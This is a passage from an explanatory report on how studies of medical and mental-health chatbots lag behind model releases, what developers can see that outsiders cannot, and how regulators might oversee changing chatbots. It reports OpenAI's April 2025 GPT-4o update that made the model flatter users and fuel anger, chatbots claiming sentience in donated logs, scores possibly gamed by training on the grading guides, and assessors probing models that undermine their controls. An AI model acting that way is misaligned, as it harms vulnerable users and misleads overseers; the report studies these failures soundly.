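In the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, close to the figure for a one-year delay. Most researchers may test earlier than Gringras and Salahshoor assumed, and so choose better models than the main estimate implies. It could also be that researchers who report dates are more careful in general and pick newer models too.

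A long delay makes the researchers' choice of model look better, but it doesn't help readers, who see the paper only once it is published. The top row of the table is the best guide for readers because it compares nearly all the papers with the best model available on the day they came out. The typical paper was already almost 15 points behind that model.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. In 1,897 papers, the main model was identified only as "ChatGPT", and Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. They could check this rule against 189 papers whose full text named the model, and found that it had overstated the gap in 119 and never understated it. The median fell to 7.49 when they left out all papers that gave no ChatGPT version, and to 2.21 when they assumed these papers had used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time. The main estimate is therefore probably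 too high.

The gap didn't grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. Many researchers in 2024 were testing GPT-4, which few models had yet overtaken by much. Better models then arrived faster than researchers switched to them. The figure of 4.07 points a year averages over this dip and jump, so it is a poor guide to the gap in 2027. But the average trend was upward under every assumption about dates, so the gap probably widened over the whole period.

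### Older models, cheaper models and unreported settings

A study can fall behind because its researchers test a model that newer ones have overtaken, or choose a cheaper model when the same company offers a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Even when they test the best model, they may not report settings that affect its answers, such as whether it could search the web or take time to reason. The capability gap accounts for a model's age and price, but not for unreported settings.

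The evidence on cheaper models is weak. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on a capability index. The calculation included only papers for which a stronger model existed, so it was bound to find a difference. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Gringras and Salahshoor's data placed exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, which differs by one day, reduced the median to 8.54 points, and on another capability index the median was zero.

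There is much stronger evidence that papers often leave out model settings. Of the full texts about models that can reason before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Of the full texts about models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied.

Readers may be unable to interpret a result if the paper omits the model's settings and the test date. For example, OpenAI accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which may have affected some studies of that model, but readers can't tell which ones unless the papers give both the setting and the test date.

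Abstracts often leave out the model as well. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. A clinician who reads only the abstract might conclude that "AI" fails at a task, when the researchers had tested one cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

### How old the models are at publication

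Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the delay in time instead of capability. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, they examined 11,628 records of medical papers. Where a title or abstract named a model, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months in the spring of 2026.

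The delay was longest for the most rigorous studies. The median randomised trial, which assigns participants to a treatment or tool at random, tested a model released 21 months before publication. For preprints, which authors post before peer review, the median was three months.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, not because trials are slow. They found that 62% of trials tested a family of models that its developer no longer updated. Among papers on families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies.

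This doesn't rule out slowness as the cause. A trial can start with a current model and take so long that the developer has abandoned it by publication. For model families still receiving updates, the main analysis also seems to have assumed that each study used a recent release, which would hide the delay in a slow trial. The comparison included only 22 trials. Their advice that researchers could design a trial so that they can replace the model partway through is still sensible.

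Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined in detail 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a successor. Only seven studies gave a precise model version, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

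These numbers don't measure how common old models are in research as a whole. That would take a random sample or a nearly complete count, as Iacono acknowledges. Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects and publication types, using an AI model to help find candidates. There was no fixed search, and nobody else checked the selection or coding. Every study included an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched.

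The hand-picked cases are more useful as counterexamples. One paper came out three days after a journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested had been released 455 to 722 days earlier. Fast publication doesn't keep research current if the researchers started with an old model or took a long time to finish.

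In all three audits, preprints tested newer models than journal articles or trials did. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. The audits may share some papers, but they used different measures and ways of selecting studies, so their agreement is better evidence than any one of their figures. Readers therefore face an awkward choice between the most current research and research that has been checked more thoroughly.

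### From GPT-4o's release to a headline

A well-known study of health advice shows how the delay builds up. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. University of Oxford researchers tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ with members of the public, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 9 February 2026, nearly 21 months after GPT-4o's release. A month later, readers could find The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article. Its headline uses the present tense and names no model, although OpenAI had by then phased out the version of ChatGPT in the study.

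*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some used one of the three models, while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

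The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task.

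Critics soon objected to the choice of models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* quotes Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, complaining that participants had used only these three. ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5.2 by then, and few people used Command R+. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point to the newspaper, saying that the company's current models were significantly better at answering health questions and citing internal data that showed fewer errors in urgent situations.

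#### What the study found about models and about people

The complaint is much weaker for identifying the condition, which was mostly a problem of communication, than for the other task. The models identified nearly every condition from the full scenario, so perfect medical knowledge could have added only about 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 60 points when people had to describe the scenario themselves. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the researchers chose these models because they already did well when given all the facts. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, also distinguishes the models' medical knowledge from what people manage to get from them.

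By contrast, the models chose the wrong action more than four times in ten even when they had every fact, and adding people lowered accuracy by only about another 12 points. A model with better judgement about urgency could have improved this result a great deal. If OpenAI's newer models have better judgement, this is the part of the study most likely to be out of date.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. About half the mistakes seemed to come from the user, according to The Star. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

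People will probably keep leaving out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, but how much harm this does depends on the chatbot. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask one than the model in the study. If the old model asked in 5% of its replies, for example, the current ones would ask in 30%, which would help but still leave most replies without a question.

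Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two participants with the same scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice from GPT-4o to rest in a dark room. The other, who also said that the headache came on suddenly, got advice to go to an emergency room. The difference was partly due to the first participant leaving out this important detail, but a doctor would probably have asked how the headache started.

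The Oxford study therefore can't show how well people would do with ChatGPT in December 2026. It does show that a chatbot can score well on complete, well-written cases and still not help the people who use it. This is Bean and colleagues' main conclusion, and they want developers to test chatbots with a wide range of real users before release. Newer models' better scores don't weaken that argument unless they come from tests with real users.

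### Does old evidence mislead?

The oncologist Vinay Prasad calls a June 2026 paper "already obsolete" because its testing ended in February. He argues that academic medicine is too slow to study AI chatbots at all.

Some studies are out of date by the time people rely on them. Axios mentions a study, led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using chatbots for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models in it included GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, so its results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots would commit the same breaches. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes tests of five chatbots in February 2025, more than a year before the results came out. The tests used questions designed to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the figure of half doesn't estimate how often they give problematic answers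 to ordinary questions, and it is now old even for difficult ones.

Comparisons between models become outdated even faster. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, asks why anyone should care which of two obsolete models is better. A comparison of last year's models is almost no help to a patient choosing between the current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

However, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, an old test can still give the right answer about a new model. They didn't repeat any of the studies they audited, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. A large gap between the model tested and the best one available at the time is a reason to check a conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

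Gringras and Salahshoor tested the common suspicion that researchers who report bad results get them by testing weak models. If so, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. After allowing for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a margin of error from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. There was therefore no detectable difference, and the margin rules out a large one. Negative papers had slightly larger gaps among journal articles (by 0.90 points) but smaller ones among preprints (by 1.72 points). They ran many such comparisons without correcting for the number, so some were likely to show differences by chance.

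This result doesn't support the idea that critics choose old models to make AI look bad. It also can't show whether a model's age affects its results, because the positive and negative papers covered different questions. Finding out would require testing old and new models on the same questions.

Another defence of older research is that many people don't use the best model. ChatGPT's free users get a different model from paying users, so a test of the cheaper model may describe more people's experience. Gringras and Salahshoor also planned to measure the gap against affordable models but lacked the historical prices, so the size of the gap between published research and the chatbots most people use is unknown.

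This defence applies to a recent cheap model but not to an old one. Developers move free users to new models too, and ChatGPT's free users stopped getting GPT-3.5 long ago. Yet at least 207 papers from 2025 and early 2026 list GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 as the best model tested.

Some failures also last from one model to the next. The Oxford participants gave the models their information in pieces. When researchers tested this problem by splitting a task across several messages instead of putting it all in one, performance dropped by 39% in older models and 33% in newer ones, according to The Decoder. The tests used simulated users, who are simpler than real ones, but the results suggest that models from GPT-5 onwards still had this weakness. In the University of Arizona's *Study*, the cardiologist Marvin Slepian complains of a similar lack of progress. His team found that chatbots gave in to misinformed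 users throughout three years of research.

A newer model can even do worse. Futurism reports a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. The difference could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous. But it doesn't support the assumption that GPT-5 was safer, which a reader would have been making if they dismissed every warning about GPT-4o as out of date.

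OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect improvements it had made in early October 2025, about two months after releasing GPT-5. That was true, and the October update may well have helped. But a developer that changes its chatbot every few weeks can say the same about almost any outside study. If the public always accepted this answer, independent research would never count, and people would have to rely on the companies' own figures. In the Axios article, the law professor Julia Powles defends peer-reviewed studies for much the same reason, saying that without them the only checks on AI systems are inside the companies that make them.

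### Which conclusions last longest

Iacono suggests a way out of this argument, which is to judge the age of each conclusion separately instead of the age of the whole paper. "Claim currency" is how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and products it describes have changed. Iacono divides claims into four kinds, and the Oxford study contains examples of each:

| Kind of claim | Example from the Oxford study | How quickly it is likely to date |
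|---|---|---|
| What models can do now, or which is best | Given all the facts, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time | Quickly, often with the next major model |
| How a product behaves | The chatbot seldom asks follow-up questions | Quickly, and sometimes without a new model |
| What kinds of mistake models make | Small differences in wording change the advice | It varies, since the same mistake may persist but become rarer |
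| How people and institutions respond | People leave out symptoms that matter | Usually slowly |

This is more useful than a fixed expiry date. A psychiatrist could stop quoting the 56.3% figure and still warn her patients that a chatbot may miss something important if they don't mention it.

The four categories are a proposal, and nobody has yet checked whether different readers would sort claims the same way, or whether the claims in the last row last longest. The boundaries are also less clear than they look in the table, because a finding about people can go out of date when the product changes. For example, if chatbots begin to question users as thoroughly as a good doctor does, what people leave out at first will matter much less.

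### Proposed remedies and whether journals use them

The easiest remedy is to name the model and the date when stating a result. In one of Iacono's examples, "Large language models achieve 68%" becomes a statement that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%. That statement will still be true in ten years. The Star's headline could have said that people got poor health advice from three chatbots released by 2024.

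Iacono also proposes that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. If an important conclusion might have changed, the authors would repeat a small set of revealing cases on the newer model and publish the result as a dated supplement, leaving the original analysis unchanged. For a study of suicide risk, these could be the conversations in which the old model came closest to missing a crisis. This would take far less work than repeating everything, but no one yet knows whether a small set of cases can reliably predict the result of a full repeat.

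Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers things like the model's version, the date of the tests, the tools it could use and the wording of the prompts. They want journals to reject papers without review if they leave out any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper's claims are about the best models available or a cheaper kind, which has to match the model tested
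- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has such a setting

Authors could provide all this in about two sentences. It is odd that the test date isn't one of the three, given how few papers report it. A separate specification for the checklist does make a missing date or version grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. The date seems essential for research on chatbots, because when a developer updates a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Instant, only the date can show whether a researcher tested it before or after the update.

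No journal appears to have adopted VERSIO-AI, which was still a draft open for comments in September 2026. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* describes GUIDE-LLM, a similar checklist for psychology and related fields that has passed peer review. The checklist's summary lists the model's version and the date of access among the core items that every paper should report.

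Journals may also need to enforce existing standards. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, authors should state which version of the system they used. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or an equivalent detail for only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, the lowest share for any kind of study that collected data. Some of the other trials may give the version only in the full text. Across medical research, the share of papers naming a model that also gave this detail rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026, so authors can evidently change their habits within a few years.

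Gringras and Salahshoor have built a free website, FrontierLag, where anyone can look up some papers by identification number and see how far the model each paper used was behind the best one at the time. The comparison is based on general capability, though, so a psychiatrist can't use it to tell whether a newer model has become any better at recognising a patient in crisis.

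## What do developers know about their chatbots that outsiders cannot check?

Developers can see how hundreds of millions of people use their products, while a psychiatrist or regulator sees a few conversations and whatever the company publishes. But a company with this data can still fail to look for the right problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with a serious fault that its tests had missed.

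### What developers have

| What the developer has | What it can show | What outsiders can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often a problem occurs across all users | Logs that a few users donate |
| Internal tests | How a model does on difficult cases before release | Their own tests, usually after release |
| Comparisons of versions on live users | Whether a change affects how similar people use the chatbot | Small trials with volunteers |
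| Dates of every change | Which version someone was using on a given day | Release notes, which may be incomplete |

A developer with both conversation logs and the dates of updates can check whether conversations about suicide went worse in the week after an update. The psychiatrists who searched hospital notes for chatbot-related psychosis had to use the dates of patients' illnesses to guess which chatbot versions they had used.

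Outsiders can seldom check what a company says about comparisons between versions of its chatbot. For example, OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. The company reports that users in internal testing showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot see how many people took part or how large a preference would have counted as meaningful.

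Developers also lack the information about outcomes that clinicians have. A chat log ends when the user closes the app, so the company usually doesn't learn whether she felt better after sleeping, called her sister or went to hospital.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o several times, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. Each update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, an automatic process scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form,

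score = weight₁ × signal₁ + weight₂ × signal₂ + …

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weight given to this signal could affect whether training favours honest or flattering replies. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.1 and the existing signals 0.9, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

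OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI checked the model in four ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. An A/B test gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said it "felt" slightly off. The staff hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

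OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to release the model because its metrics were good or hold it back because a few colleagues were uneasy. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

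The A/B test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to train the model, and people tend to rate an agreeable chatbot highly. A more flattering model should do well on such a test, so a good result was not evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. Testing ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's initial explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

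OpenAI also didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but the release process didn't yet include that work. The company knew about the risk in general but didn't measure it in this model.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is hard to quantify, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Because it had expected the April update to be a subtle change, OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance and had included too little detail in the release notes. It promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

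This account is easier to believe because it embarrasses OpenAI. But the company doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly users in the A/B test preferred the new model, so outsiders can't judge whether the warning was obvious or easy to miss.

### How many users show signs of serious distress?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often people showed signs of serious trouble while using ChatGPT. Platformer used a figure of 800 million weekly users to convert OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

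| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

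To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside experts review them, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in real use. Such conversations are rare, so even a low rate of false flags can inflate the estimate. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 560 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, giving an estimate of 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. If OpenAI then cut the false flags to one in 10,000, the estimate would drop to 0.07% without any change in the users.

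OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. It doesn't give the detection system's error rates, so outsiders can't put a margin of error on the estimates. The estimates do show that these conversations are common enough to matter, even if the true numbers are several times smaller, but they aren't diagnoses or a count of the people whom ChatGPT has made ill.

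#### How much better was the new model?

Alongside the estimates, OpenAI reported large improvements from an update to GPT-5 that month. It measured them in three ways:

| | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests | Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | August version of GPT-5 | Previous version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
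| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The clinicians saw much less improvement than the automated tests showed. In the tests on psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas the clinicians found a drop of 39%. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% in the tests and 42% according to the clinicians. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model than the one used for comparison in the tests. OpenAI had already reported that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so one might have expected the clinicians to see the larger improvement.

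They judged a different set of conversations, which may explain part of the difference. But two things suggest that the automated tests exaggerate. First, OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to score it, so the model may have learned what the guides reward without becoming equally good in a psychiatrist's judgment. Second, OpenAI built the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its addendum to the GPT-5 safety report.

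Choosing cases this way makes any later model look better. If two equally good models each failed at random on one reply in five, and testers kept only the conversations in which the older model failed, the older model would score zero on them and the newer one would score 80%. The effect on OpenAI's tests must have been smaller, since the previous GPT-5 still passed 27% to 77% of the time, but it could account for some of the gain.

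The clinicians' ratings are therefore the best guide to the size of the improvement, even though the clinicians agreed with each other only fairly well. The ratings suggest that the update removed somewhat under half of the bad replies in difficult conversations, which is a real gain but well below the headline figure of 65% to 80%.

### Can anyone compare the companies' safety reports?

Developers release most major models with a "system card" that describes the model and its safety tests. After the October 2025 update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard testing for new models. Readers might hope to use these cards to track how the scores change over time.

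However, the tests keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes a test of mental health conversations in which language models play users and try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published five weeks later, adds a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October and includes both tests.

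Testing whole conversations is progress, but the scores can't be compared with the 92% or 97% from October 2025. The two cards from October 2026 are more comparable because they share the same two tests, provided OpenAI used the same simulated users and scoring for both.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website. That change doesn't protect people who use chatbots that other companies build on Anthropic's models, because those companies write their own system prompts. Those people could have received the weaker responses without the fix. A single score for "Claude" would not show this difference between products.

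Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several exchanges. The company says the safety instructions on claude.ai again improved the model's behaviour.

The companies also divide mental health risks into different categories. The mental health section of one Anthropic card covers suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, whereas OpenAI's categories in 2025 were psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, now a year old, mostly gave safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, under broad headings such as text safety and tone. Readers could see whether those scores had risen or fallen, but not what the earlier scores were.

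Outsiders can therefore sometimes compare consecutive versions of one company's chatbot, but they can't compare chatbots from different companies, even when both companies report results on suicide. Each company chooses its own test conversations and decides what counts as a good reply, so a chatbot that scores 90% on hard cases may be safer than one that scores 99% on easy ones.

### What outsiders use instead

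Outside researchers can get better evidence by working with a developer. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

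Voice chat at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text did, but the advantage shrank among people who used it a lot. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

The last result is quoted most often, but it is the hardest to explain from the trial. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Most participants used it for only about five minutes a day, so their results are a poor guide to the effects on someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

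For the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, without people reading them, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. OpenAI can identify these users from its logs, while a university study that recruited 1,000 people would include few of them.

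Researchers can also ask users to donate their logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Mehta and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They labelled the messages with 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations. Such messages could have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed could have prompted them.

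This is far more detailed than a hospital note that mentions ChatGPT in passing, and it doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. But the percentages describe 19 people, who averaged more than 20,000 messages each. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had already appeared in news stories. The sample excludes people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, as well as people who died, deleted their chats or still believe what the chatbot told them. The logs are therefore good evidence of how a conversation can go wrong, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

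OpenAI's estimates have roughly the opposite weakness. They cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, but outsiders can't read any of the conversations behind them.

### The case for wider access

Independent researchers with access to logs could check whether a company's detection system finds the conversations it is meant to find. They could apply the same definition of a problem to every month of logs since 2025, which would show whether problems rose or fell with each update. With users' consent, they could also link conversations to medical records to learn what happened to people after they closed the app.

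Privacy is a serious objection to letting outsiders read users' chats. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families. Removing names doesn't make these conversations anonymous, because a few details about a divorce, a workplace and an illness can identify the writer to anyone who knows her. If users feared that strangers would read their chats, some who are in danger might not mention it.

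Companies also have commercial and security reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Publishing a test can also spoil it, since a developer could then train a model to pass that specific test.

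These objections count strongly against releasing logs but much less against other kinds of access. A company could run an outside researcher's classifier on its own computers and return only monthly totals. It could also publish its definitions, its detection system's error rates and the dates of every change without exposing any users. A rival would probably gain little from knowing how often OpenAI's system wrongly flags someone, such as a novelist, as having psychosis.

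### Do the new outside assessors look at emotional harm?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Neither company has asked them to assess emotional harm to users.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's statement that the initial work focuses on models "during training and internal use". That leaves out the conversations the public has with ChatGPT. The four organisations' tasks fit this description:

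- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and plans to test its monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
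- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to covering users' mental health and emotional reliance, but it doesn't mention either. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user to keep her talking could count as manipulative, and sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking.

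METR has access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broad task for the consulting firm that includes testing models and their safeguards. The task could cover conversations about suicide, though Anthropic doesn't mention them specifically.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which argues for such arrangements, recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and model alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Emotional harm is not among these starting points, so the companies did not remove it from the proposal. The priorities are reasonable for people worried about catastrophic accidents, and assessing them requires evidence that exists only inside a company. However, the evidence on emotional harm also exists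 only inside a company.

Critics also doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

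The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic has already used similar powers over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Evidence about emotional harm would seldom help rivals in that way, so an assessor studying it should be able to publish more.

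An assessor would also need to stay on as new models are released. OpenAI published four system cards between 3 September and 17 November 2026, or about one every 25 days, ending with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). During a six-week review, a newer model would probably come out. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with a detailed report at least every quarter, which would let assessors track the same measures of emotional harm from one version to the next.

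## How can regulators oversee a chatbot whose model changes after review?

A review before release covers only one version of a chatbot. To oversee later versions, regulators can approve a plan for future changes, collect evidence while people use the product, or set duties that apply whichever model the chatbot uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering the first two for medical chatbots, and several US states have set duties for chatbots that the FDA doesn't review. None of these approaches has much of a track record with chatbots yet.

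### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may pass useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared when a serious risk appears.

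Chatbots only partly fit Collingridge's pattern. A developer can change the product quickly even when hundreds of millions of people use it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users' attachment is harder to reverse, as the #keep4o protests showed. Each new model may also fail in new ways, so the early period of not knowing the risks keeps returning. Regulators can therefore face both halves of the dilemma, unknown risks and resistance to change, at the same time.

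Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, since nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough. For a chatbot, that means finding out early when a version is doing harm and being able to make the developer withdraw it. The FDA's recent proposals would partly allow this, but they apply only to products that count as medical devices.

### Why device law fits chatbots badly

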